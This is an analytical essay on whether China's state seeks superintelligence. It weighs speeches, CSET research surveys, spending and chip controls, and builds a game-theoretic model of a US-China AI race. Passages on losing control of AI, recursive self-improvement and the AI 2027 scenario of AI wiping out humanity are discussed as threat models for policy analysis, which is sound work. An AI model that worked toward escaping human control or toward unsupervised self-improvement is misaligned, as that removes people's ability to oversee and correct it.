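### How much a statement should change one's mind

A statement is evidence of a policy only to the extent that it would be less likely without the policy. Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the legislature's Standing Committee in 2018 that human-level intelligence in machines was "the grand ultimate goal of AI", in DigiChina's translation. This is weak evidence of a national ambition, because a professor explaining the field to lawmakers would describe it that way whatever the government planned. Tan went on to say that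 general AI was only at its starting stage and that unrealistic goals had caused several of the field's past downturns.

Some invented numbers, none of them estimates about China, make the rule more precise. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the state aims at superintelligence. A chief executive then gives a speech predicting superintelligence. The analyst thinks such a speech is 80 per cent likely if the state has that aim and 60 per cent likely if it doesn't, because the company has cloud services to sell either way.

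In 1,000 cases like this one, the state would have the aim in 300, and the executive would give the speech in 240 of those. The state would lack the aim in the other 700, and the executive would give the speech in 420 of those. The state would therefore have the aim in 240 of the 660 cases with a speech, or about 36 per cent, so the speech raises the analyst's belief by only about six points from the original 30 per cent.

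Now suppose the analyst finds no speech but does find a dedicated line for superintelligence in the central budget. Such a line would be 50 per cent likely if the state had the aim and 5 per cent likely if it didn't, since a ministry might have used a fashionable word for something else. It would appear in 150 of the 300 cases where the state has the aim and in 35 of the 700 where it doesn't. The probability that the state has the aim is then 150 out of 185, or about 81 per cent.

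The general formula uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (likelihood of the evidence if the aim exists ÷ likelihood if it doesn't)

The speech is 1.33 times as likely if the state has the aim as if it doesn't, and the budget line is 10 times as likely. Only this ratio determines how strong the evidence is, so the budget line is far better evidence, even though a state with the aim is less likely to produce it than the speech.

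The disagreement with Johnson, who took Eddie Wu's speech as a sign of the party-state's view, depends on how likely such a speech is when the state has no such aim. If a Chinese executive would hardly dare to talk about superintelligence without official approval, the estimate of 60 per cent is much too high. At 20 per cent, the same speech would raise the analyst's belief from 30 to 63 per cent. Johnson's reading therefore needs evidence that executives stay quiet on this subject when the state has no such aim, but Wu's commercial reasons for giving the speech suggest that they don't.

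Speeches by executives who read the same American essays and watch one another's keynotes are not independent, so each additional speech adds less evidence. Eight independent speeches would together be about as strong evidence as the budget line, since 1.33 to the eighth power is roughly 10. If seven of the executives are copying the eighth, however, the analyst learns little more from all eight speeches than from one.

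### Secrecy

A government that wanted superintelligence might keep that goal out of its public documents, so finding no mention of it there is weak evidence about whether a programme exists.

Failing to find a budget line is weaker evidence against the aim if the state would probably hide the programme. With the invented figures above, it would lower the analyst's belief from 30 to 18 per cent. If secrecy made a public budget line only 10 per cent likely even with the aim, the belief would fall only to 29 per cent. Secrecy makes a hidden programme harder to disprove, but no more probable. A government with a secret programme might also well want companies to stop talking about the subject. If that made the chief executive's speech only 40 per cent likely, compared with 60 per cent without a programme, hearing it should lower the analyst's belief from 30 to about 22 per cent.

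A secret programme would still need chips, electricity, buildings and people. Advanced chips are scarce in China, so companies would notice if a large share went to an unidentified buyer. A very large data centre needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Well-known researchers might leave their companies without announcing a new employer, stop attending conferences abroad or stop publishing. Each of these signs has innocent explanations. For example, companies keep research secret for commercial reasons, and a big data centre may serve cloud customers. Several of these signs at the same institution would be harder to explain innocently.

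When a country stops publishing on a subject, its silence can reveal more than if it had never published on it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. China does publish on general AI, so analysts could notice if it stopped. For example, a draft call for projects from 2022, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议*, asks for basic theory for "more general" AI and lists the ability to evolve among the bottlenecks that researchers should overcome. If calls like this disappeared while the scientists who used to answer them kept their jobs and their computers, the change would be worth investigating.

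China's own bomb programme left visible traces before its first test. In August 1964, American intelligence analysts concluded from satellite photographs that a site at Lop Nur, in the western desert, was being prepared for a nuclear test. They expected the test to come after the end of the year, but China exploded its first bomb that October.

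## What research programmes and spending show

Research programmes can be better evidence of intent than speeches because they require funding. Much of the foreign work on Chinese general AI research comes from a small team at CSET led by William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources. Since 2020 the team has counted papers, traced institutes and read official announcements, and it concludes that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. The counts are useful but support a weaker conclusion.

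### 850 papers on human-like thinking

In July 2023 CSET published a survey of Chinese research on AI that imitates human cognition. The team searched in Chinese and English for papers from 2018 to 2022 in a dozen areas, including memory, common sense, self-awareness, planning and learning from few examples. After several rounds of selection, it had 850 papers by scientists with Chinese affiliations. More than 2,000 people wrote them. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi were among the ten authors with at least seven papers each.

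The team inferred that China's claim to be working towards AGI was genuine. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* goes further, saying China is moving towards broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy".

The team selected the 850 papers because their research might lead to general AI, and discarded thousands of others on subjects such as self-driving cars and drones. The sample can therefore show that such research exists, but not how much of Chinese AI research it makes up. The team acknowledges this limit, and also that outsiders could not reproduce its expert's choices. Only 61 of the papers were about AGI in general. The rest dealt with narrower problems, such as computer vision or robot navigation, that a scientist can work on without being interested in AGI.

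State funding also helped papers qualify. Early on, the team scored papers to decide whose authors to look up next, and it gave a point for a grant from a national body. The collection therefore can't show what share of this research the state pays for.

Beijing is clearly the main centre for this research. In the survey, five institutions there account for 70 per cent of the papers. That figure is almost certainly too high, because it is the sum of the five institutions' totals, so a paper that two of them share counts twice. Two of the five, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the academy's university, have overlapping staff.

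### What "merging" human and artificial intelligence means

The team describes part of this research as a plan to "merge" human and artificial intelligence, which sounds transhumanist. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) traces this to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. The Chinese word they translate is *hunhe* (混合), which usually means "mixed" or "hybrid", as in Zheng Nanning's "hybrid-augmented intelligence". Hannas and Chang write "mixed" and "hybrid" when they quote the 2017 plan directly, and use "merger" only in their own commentary.

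CSET gives the word two senses. In the figurative sense, AI becomes friendlier to people, for example by helping them make decisions. In the literal sense, the differences in how AI and the brain work and interact disappear. Engineers could go a long way towards the literal sense by building a machine that works like a brain, without altering any people.

The programme covers three fields. In brain-inspired AI, scientists describe mathematically what living neurons do and build software or chips that do the same. In connectomics, they map the connections in a brain to simulate it. The third field is brain-computer interfaces, which read electrical signals from the brain and can turn them into actions. Only interfaces could enhance people, since the other two fields are about designing machines.

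The machine side is much larger. In January 2018 the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main source of grants for individual scientists, listed nine categories of AI inspired by cognition and neuroscience. Eight covered subjects such as models of memory and brain-like chips, and one covered brain-computer interfaces. Hannas and Chang also surveyed Chinese AI scientists, 74 per cent of whom expected brain-inspired research to produce general AI. Among specialists in the field the figure was 83 per cent, though researchers are likely to be optimistic about a field they have chosen.

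Enhancement is nevertheless a real research topic. According to CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, China is using interfaces first developed for medical treatment to augment human cognition. The 2023 survey had set aside 4,078 Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces for this later study, but only a few focused on AGI. Ming Dong, a medical engineer at Tianjin University whom Hannas and Chang quote, is openly transhumanist. He said in 2019 that the future lay in "making AI a part of human beings" and called a barrier-free blend of the two inevitable.

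*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) quotes Wu Zhaohui, the former vice-minister of science and technology, on building a virtual brain and using interfaces to integrate it with a biological one. Wu said that the 2017 plan's idea of hybrid intelligence came from this understanding. No other former official has come so close to endorsing a merger. But he called the result "a new form of future AI", which suggests a machine that draws on living brains rather than an improved human. His account of the idea's origin also differs from Zheng's, which was about leaving people in charge of uncertain decisions.

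Huang Tiejun, the head of a state-backed institute, was blunter at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2019. In Hannas and Chang's condensed version of his remarks, he said that people should "absolutely" build superintelligence, because humans evolve too slowly and face problems they can't solve alone. "Our human race is only at one stage," he said. "Why stop?" This endorsement goes beyond his 2015 article. But two years later he co-wrote the warning about an intelligence explosion, so the remarks are a poor guide even to his own settled view.

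### The critics of large language models

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) quotes ten scientists who doubt that large language models alone will lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun compared China's progress with such models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that the models need too much data and computing power, reason poorly and fail to detect their own errors.

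The team then looked for matching research. Its searches found 78 papers, of which it kept 63 and highlighted 24. It inferred that China has a state-driven plan to pursue several paths to general AI at once, while American companies focus almost entirely on language models. It thought the plan might succeed as China's early investment in solar panels did.

The study searched for critics, so it doesn't show how common their view is. Several of the highlighted papers are about improving language models, not replacing them. One presents a method for adapting a model more efficiently, and another surveys ways to reduce false answers. Tang Jie of Zhipu, which builds language models, is also among the critics. Tang argued that models should also learn by acting in the world.

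The technical criticism by Hannas and colleagues is also dated. They wrote that language models had no explicit mechanism for reasoning and that there was no theoretical basis for expecting one to emerge, but models now reason far better than they did then. The finding that China funds several approaches still stands, but a science agency with no particular goal would also fund several.

### Wuhan's simulated city

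The Wuhan study describes two projects in the city's East Lake high-tech zone. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone announced a general AI platform to supply local industry. In November 2022 a group led by Peking University founded a second institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator".

The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people. Each simulated person has values that influence their behaviour, and the developers run the model to see what effects a decision might have. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and said it could help officials manage very large cities, partly by monitoring the movement of people.

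Hannas and colleagues expect this to lead eventually to AGI, through a cycle in which AI helps govern the city, learns from how people respond and grows more capable. They write that the developers intend to extend the system across China. The team based the study on Chinese news reports and official websites, and did not measure what the system can do.

The description of the simulator fits a planning and surveillance tool better than a machine growing into AGI. The simulator learns from data about Wuhan and from a model of the city, not by acting in the city and seeing what happens. The study quotes the developers' hopes but gives no example of the system becoming more intelligent through use.

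Evidence for the national rollout is also thin. The study relies partly on one institute's slogan, "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", but many provincial institutes say similar things. It also relies on China's habit of testing policies locally first, which shows how a rollout would happen if Beijing wanted one. The study cites a call for projects from the National Natural Science Foundation as proof of state backing for the simulator. In the quoted passage, the foundation requests realistic simulations "driven by physical processes" and mentions neither Wuhan nor social governance.

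The platform's partners, one of which makes Chinese AI chips, were probably promising general AI on Chinese hardware. Their stated goal, translated as "autonomously controllable AGI", uses the Chinese set phrase *zizhu kekong*. The English could be misread as describing an AI that controls itself.

The computing power is also modest. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts the platform's main model, reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI. If the centre's figure refers to the same kind of arithmetic, it has the power of about 400 H100s. All of Wuhan's centres together were due to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s on the same assumption.

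### Robots as a path to AGI

Hannas, Chang and colleagues extended the argument from one city to the whole country in *China's Embodied AI* (December 2025). Embodied AI controls robots, vehicles or other physical systems and learns from its surroundings. The team counted Chinese papers on the subject from January 2022 to September 2025. The number rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University had the most papers, with 43, followed by Peking University with 26.

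The paper links an earlier, temporary rise in the first quarter of 2023 to the opening of research centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but by its own timeline the Beijing centre opened only in November 2023. The later growth fits official support better, since Beijing's measures on general AI mentioned embodied intelligence in May 2023 and the premier's work report did so in March 2025.

The study infers that China is pursuing both a richer economy and AGI. Its best evidence is an October 2024 guide, issued by the National Library of Standards, that grades embodied AI by stages and makes AGI the last one. So at least some people in the standards system see robots as leading to AGI. But grading the stages doesn't commit anyone to reaching the last one. Beijing's action plan for 2025 to 2027 sets targets of about 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan, and the city could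 meet both without getting closer to AGI. The study concedes that the research might simply produce more useful robots.

### Do state-funded papers show a national goal?

Hannas's team thinks that China's research programmes, read together with official plans, show a state policy of pursuing AGI. In a reply to American commentators who praised China for concentrating on applications, CSET wrote that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". The team can also point to BIGAI, which in October 2022 became the host of China's only national key laboratory for general AI. This is stronger evidence than papers on computer vision, because the central government grants that status and chose general AI as the laboratory's named subject.

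The name's value as evidence depends on what "general AI" means. In *China’s Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected the term "AGI" and took the Chinese phrase to mean more broadly capable AI, which might or might not match human ability. The CSET team later changed its view, saying that Chinese authors use the two terms interchangeably and that both countries have "the same endgame" in mind. It reasonably cited the Chinese term's origin, since the researcher Pei Wang proposed it for the same concept that Ben Goertzel had popularised in English as AGI. But the term's meaning drifted when city governments began applying it to chatbots.

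The 2017 plan also uses the phrase "first-mover advantage", an ordinary business term that governments apply to batteries and electric cars. The team reads a great deal into it. To Hannas and Chang, it suggests a country whose early lead in AI grows until no other country can compete. The 2022 report explains that AI might build better versions of itself. On that reading, the phrase would amount to a plan for recursive self-improvement.

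Applying the team's test to the United States shows that papers are weak evidence of a country's goals. American defence agencies gave Zhu many grants while he worked in California. In 2015 IARPA, the research agency of American intelligence, sought partners for its own programme on brain-inspired AI. Few people would conclude from this that Washington had made AGI a national goal. Any country with a large AI research community is likely to produce such papers and grants, whatever its leaders intend.

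Other analysts reject the idea that AGI is a national goal. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that China's top leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. They saw no sign of investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the China consultancy Sinolytics, also says that Beijing has not officially designated AGI as a national goal. The five-year plan of March 2026 did little to change this, as its only instruction on general AI was to "explore" it.

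The CSET studies show that the state has openly paid for research on general AI for years, through several institutions and by several methods. General AI is therefore one of the state's research interests, but a national goal would also need a target, a deadline or an unusual share of resources, and none of the studies finds any of these. They contain even less about superintelligence as a state aim.

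### Money and computing power

Training the largest models requires huge numbers of chips working together, so a government that wanted superintelligence would probably concentrate money, chips and researchers in a few places. One that wanted wide deployment would spread them among industries and cities. The figures below measure different things, so they show the scale of the difference but not an exact ratio.

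| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Large financing programme | Bank of China: $28 billion a year for five years from 2025, for the whole AI industry | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project: an intended $100 billion a year |
| Big technology companies | Alibaba: about $17.5 billion a year for three years from 2025 | In 2024, Amazon $77.8 billion, Microsoft $75.6 billion and Google $52.6 billion; in 2026, about $650 billion for the largest companies together |
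| AI start-ups, early 2025 | None valued above $3.3 billion, except perhaps DeepSeek | OpenAI $300 billion, Anthropic $61.5 billion |
| New funding in 2026 | Zhipu: 33.5 billion yuan (nearly $5 billion); embodied AI companies: 20 billion yuan in two months | |
| Chips | Over 1 million added in 2024, mostly in small clusters; one cluster of over 100,000 Chinese chips by September 2026 | Clusters of 100,000 by early 2025; data centres with hundreds of thousands by 2026 |

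Most of the 2024 and 2025 figures come from ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between someone who believes China is rushing towards AGI and someone who doubts it. The $650 billion estimate is from the investment firm Bridgewater, and Kyle Chan cited it in testimony to the US Congress in April 2026. The Bank of China's and Alibaba's commitments total about 7 per cent of that sum. This understates Chinese spending because it leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and others, but adding them would not close the gap.

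Hannas and Chang warn against comparing budgets at all, because China acquires so much technology from abroad without paying to develop it. This is a reasonable point about algorithms, which people can copy, but it applies much less to computing power, which depends on physical data centres.

State spending is the best test of state intent, and China's is spread across many technologies. The Bank of China's programme covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as chips and models. ChinaTalk's sceptic says that the government's AI "megaproject" cost only $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. Zhipu has set aside about nine times as much for recursive self-improvement alone. After the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round that also covered the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects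 were to build data centres with 1,024 chips each by 2025, about a hundredth the size of the largest American clusters at the time.

The government also has less to spend than its ambitions suggest. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that revenue in China's main public budget fell in 2025, for the first time in over 30 years outside the pandemic. The combined deficit reached a record 9 per cent of GDP. The state could still pay for one very large computing cluster, but it would have to take the money from other spending.

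Company spending fits both aims. Alibaba's data centres can train larger models as well as serve cloud customers, while Zhipu's budget for recursive self-improvement has a narrower purpose. The 20 billion yuan for embodied AI is mostly a commercial investment in robots. The commission converts that sum to $5 billion, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $3 billion.

### The effect of chip controls

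The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes the spending figures harder to interpret. China may have built few giant clusters because nobody wanted them, or because nobody could buy the chips. ChinaTalk's believer argues that Chinese companies would build the clusters if they had the hardware. The sceptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres that often stood partly idle.

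The sceptic has the better argument about the government, which could have tried to gather the chips but did not. The argument is weaker for companies, because a laboratory can't take chips that belong to a city or a telephone operator. ChinaTalk was also writing in early 2025, when it could say that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. Zhipu now uses such a cluster, although each Chinese chip does less work than a leading American one, and Tang's result was about running a model, not training one.

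The controls may also explain part of what CSET presents as a strategy. The commission reads the five-year plan's support for several paths to general AI as a deliberate hedge, since a country short of chips has good reason to look for methods that need fewer of them. The shortage can't be the whole explanation, because China approved its 15-year brain project in 2016, long before the controls. It is a much better explanation for the recent enthusiasm for small models and robots.

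Another way round the shortage is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu of doing this. Distillation saves computing power and helps a company catch up, but it is less useful for getting ahead because someone else has to build the stronger model first.

Beijing's response to the controls is better evidence of its priorities. According to industry reports cited by the commission, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips, and the authorities then pressed it to use Chinese chips for its next model. DeepSeek ran into unstable performance, slow connections between Huawei's chips and limited software. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would more likely have let its best-known laboratory use the best chips it could get. Officials seem to have accepted a delay to reduce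 dependence on America, which is consistent with a state that wants AI throughout its economy for decades. It is also consistent with a state planning a long, independent effort to build superintelligence, but the spending figures offer no specific evidence of such a plan.

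## Do these statements show a race to superintelligence?

Many Americans describe AI development as a race between the United States and China to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of the Chinese plans or budgets described above makes superintelligence a goal. There could still be a race, because two countries can end up racing without either having planned to.

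### Three views of what China is doing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commissioners evidently thought America had a rival in this race, but their recommendation is not evidence that China is racing.

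ASPI Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024), published by a Canberra defence think tank, made the claim about China more directly. However, the intelligence explosion appears only in the headline, and the article never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It discusses Xi's hope that AI will revive the economy and Chinese military analysts who want to use AI to control the will of enemy commanders. Much of it concerns obstacles the Party has created, such as censorship and restrictions on data, so "controlled" seems to mean controlled by the Party. Liu and colleagues had used the same phrase in 2021 for an explosion that humanity could survive. The article shows that Xi wants China to lead in AI, which few people dispute. Johnson makes a more substantial argument for the same view, reading the official plans as making AGI central to Beijing's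 strategy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race to superintelligence in June 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that China could compete "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". So even a leading advocate of racing did not think China's leaders had started to race. Aschenbrenner also argued that a long American lead would make everyone safer, because America could use part of it for safety research. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan depends on China not attacking while America pulls ahead, and on Washington using its lead for safety.

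Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, argues in a 2026 chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these people probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating, since much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, is also sceptical. It compares the belief that China wants superintelligence to the domino theory, which the writer blames for American deaths in Vietnam.

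In November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for proof that China was racing to AGI and found nothing substantial. ChinaTalk's staged debate of April 2025, *Is China racing to AGI?*, also favoured the sceptic, partly because private companies were doing most of the work while officials concentrated on practical uses.

A story's origin doesn't determine whether it is true, though. A company that profits from fear of China may still be right about China, and American writers would dominate this subject anyway if Chinese writers were less free to discuss it. The ChinaTalk debate is also out of date, as its editors warned it would be, because it came before Eddie Wu's speech and before Zhipu set aside money for recursive self-improvement. Those events weaken the sceptic's case about Chinese companies but provide little evidence about the government.

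A third view is that China is running a different race, to spread AI and win foreign markets. Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing who often talks with officials, compares Americans to Daoists seeking immortality in his September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*. He says they expect a large model to reach sudden enlightenment and become godlike. He compares Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman who keeps improving at particular trades, in mines, ports, hospitals and "even battlefields". Di wants the state to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, at a loss if necessary. He calls this a "land-grabbing" mentality and likens China's open models to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside.

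Di describes the government's priorities convincingly, but his explanation for them is weaker. He attributes Chinese pragmatism to a deep-rooted disbelief in gods, yet Wu announced his path to superintelligence in the same month, and Di concedes that DeepSeek and others have followed the Americans into general AI. He also suggests that AI may approach the "singularity" forever without reaching it. Some of his evidence that Americans exaggerate AI's abilities is already out of date. He wrote that some firms had found AI slower at coding than ordinary programmers, but a year later an AI agent did most of the work of getting Zhipu's model running on its giant cluster.

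Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who introduced the English translation, agrees that China's leaders seem to favour practical uses. But she sees in Xi a "no less messianic belief" that AI can solve all the country's problems. A leader with that belief could push AI very hard without thinking about superintelligence.

### What counts as racing

Part of this disagreement is about what "race" means. If it means trying to lead the world in AI, China has been racing since at least 2017, when the State Council set its goal for 2030. Di would probably accept that description.

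If a race means trying to reach superintelligence first, we should expect a target, a concentration of chips and money, and secrecy. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies' habit of releasing open models supports their view, because a government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would be unlikely to let rivals download its best models. But releasing open models also helps a company that is behind win users. The evidence against a race would be stronger if a Chinese laboratory took the lead and kept releasing its models openly.

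America doesn't fully meet this definition either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

There is better evidence for a race dynamic than for a race to superintelligence. In a race dynamic, each side speeds up and takes less care because it believes the other is doing so, even if neither is interested in superintelligence. Trump's government has cited the danger of losing ground as a reason to avoid regulation, and Beijing has treated American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Each government is already using the other as a reason not to slow down, though this does not prove that any laboratory has dropped a safety test.

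It is also unclear whether trying to catch up counts as racing. Di put China close behind America in 2025, and by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI. A follower can copy what works and skip the leader's failed experiments, but following makes sense only if second place is worth having. A government content to follow probably doesn't believe that the first superintelligence would bring permanent dominance. It may think, like some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite, that espionage would soon erase any lead.

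A close follower, however, looks to the leader much like a rival about to overtake. Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety. On that view, China could intensify the race without trying to win it, because even if it only copied, Americans would have less time to make AI safe.

The answer also depends on whose statements count. Those who think China is racing can point to executives such as Wu and institute directors such as Zhu Songchun, while sceptics point to what Xi and the national plans leave out. In America the government's statements are closer to those of the boldest speakers. The president talks about winning, and the White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. If only official statements count, America looks more like it is racing than China does. But this test makes governments that say little in public look less like they are racing,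 and China's says much less than America's.

### How a misreading could start a race

Each side can easily mistake the views of the other's boldest speakers for government policy. An American official might take Wu's roadmap for a state plan. A Chinese official might take the commission's Manhattan Project proposal for American policy, although the commission only advises Congress, and prominent Americans opposed the idea. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned with Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks in 2025 that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China. Di makes a similar mistake when he treats Silicon Valley's hopes as those of Americans in general.

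The original Manhattan Project owed much to fears among scientists who had fled Europe that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators had found that the German programme was far behind, but the American project continued.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Suppose each country can either rush or be careful, developing AI only as fast as it can make it safe. The table gives invented values for the outcomes, with America's value first and China's second.

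| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| America is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America rushes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both are careful. If China is careful, America gets 4 by being careful too and only 3 by rushing. If China rushes, America gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. America's best choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that China will rush:

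value of being careful = 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*

value of rushing = 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 50 per cent. America should be careful if *p* is lower and rush if it is higher.

In the earlier example, the analyst's probability that the state aimed at superintelligence rose after a chief executive's speech to either 36 or 63 per cent, depending on how freely the analyst thought executives could speak. Suppose for simplicity that a state with this aim rushes and a state without it is careful. At 36 per cent, being careful is worth 2.56 and rushing 2.28, so the speech leads to advice to be careful. At 63 per cent, being careful is worth 1.48 and rushing 1.74, so the same speech leads to advice to rush.

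If America then rushes, China will see it building data centres and hiding its research, which is far better evidence of rushing than a speech. China will rush too, so the Americans who misread the speech will seem to have been right, and each country will get a payoff of 1 instead of 4.

If rushing alone were instead worth 5, because the winner would dominate the world, each country would do better by rushing, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Learning that China had no plan to race would not make America careful, so the two countries would need an agreement that each could verify.

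Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to think the prize in a race to superintelligence is worth less than it seems. First, America might lose. Second, a race could lead to war. AI systems can't be counted the way missiles can, so both sides might believe they were stronger. Leaders short of time might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, or might attack a rival whose AI was visibly in an intelligence explosion. Conflict over Taiwan would also become more likely, because its factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Third, people might lose control of AI altogether, since a race leaves less time for safety research and the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone.

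Losing control would hurt the winner too. Suppose it were worth −10 to each country, and that a country rushing alone had a probability *q* of causing it. Rushing alone would then be worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*. If *q* were above about 7 per cent, this would be less than the 4 each country would get if both were careful, so it would be better to be careful if the other side was.

The same danger does much less to stop a race that has begun, because if China is already racing, America may suffer the disaster whatever it does. If one racer creates a 10 per cent risk, America should stay out only if joining would raise the total risk above about 18 per cent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang similarly warned, citing the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

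Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race, but might feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. They rely on other analysts, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and ChinaTalk, and do not examine Chinese policy documents themselves, but the five-year plan and the spending figures support their conclusion.

They recommend that countries share their safety research, even with rivals, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, America told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because methods that make an AI model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A government might therefore hesitate to share them.

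### How Chinese media covered *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story about American and Chinese companies racing to superintelligence. In the story, China's government starts taking AGI seriously in mid-2026 and gathers the country's AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal an American model. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, a small American committee makes AI safe just in time and reaches a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence.

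A Chinese article about the forecast appeared within a day, and two mainstream outlets, Sina Finance and The Paper, carried it. The article's timeline kept the technical milestones, including AI that learns to improve itself, but left out everything about China. Someone posted a 46-minute excerpt of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the video site Bilibili, but the excerpt ended before they discussed the race with China. The most faithful retelling among the early Chinese posts was on a site for programmers, where it was labeled science fiction and had 24 views after two weeks.

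The argument was livelier on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a discussion drew about 155,000 views in a few days. Many commenters objected that the story cast China as the villain, and some suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. A blogger on Tencent News responded to the line about China waking up in 2026 by joking that China already had.

We don't know whether writers, editors or officials removed the passages about China. The original website was still accessible in China at the time, even though the story includes a coup against the Party. If Beijing had seen AGI as a national security matter, we might expect it to have blocked the site and given the media an official line. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, because Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise crowds, and most of these posts had few readers.

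Because of the edits, people who read only the mainstream article learned that machines might take over the world, but not that some Americans expected a contest with China to help bring this about. Officials could still read the original. The date that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for China's awakening has passed, and there is no public sign that Beijing has merged the research of its leading AI companies.

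### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Their governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Shortly before the Washington visit, they included AI in their regular trade consultations for the first time, China's commerce ministry announced (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House and Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders still agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

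By then Trump, who dislikes the term "AI", was trying to replace it with "super intelligence", or SI, throughout the federal government. American officials used the new term consistently when they briefed reporters on the summit, according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The White House therefore announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

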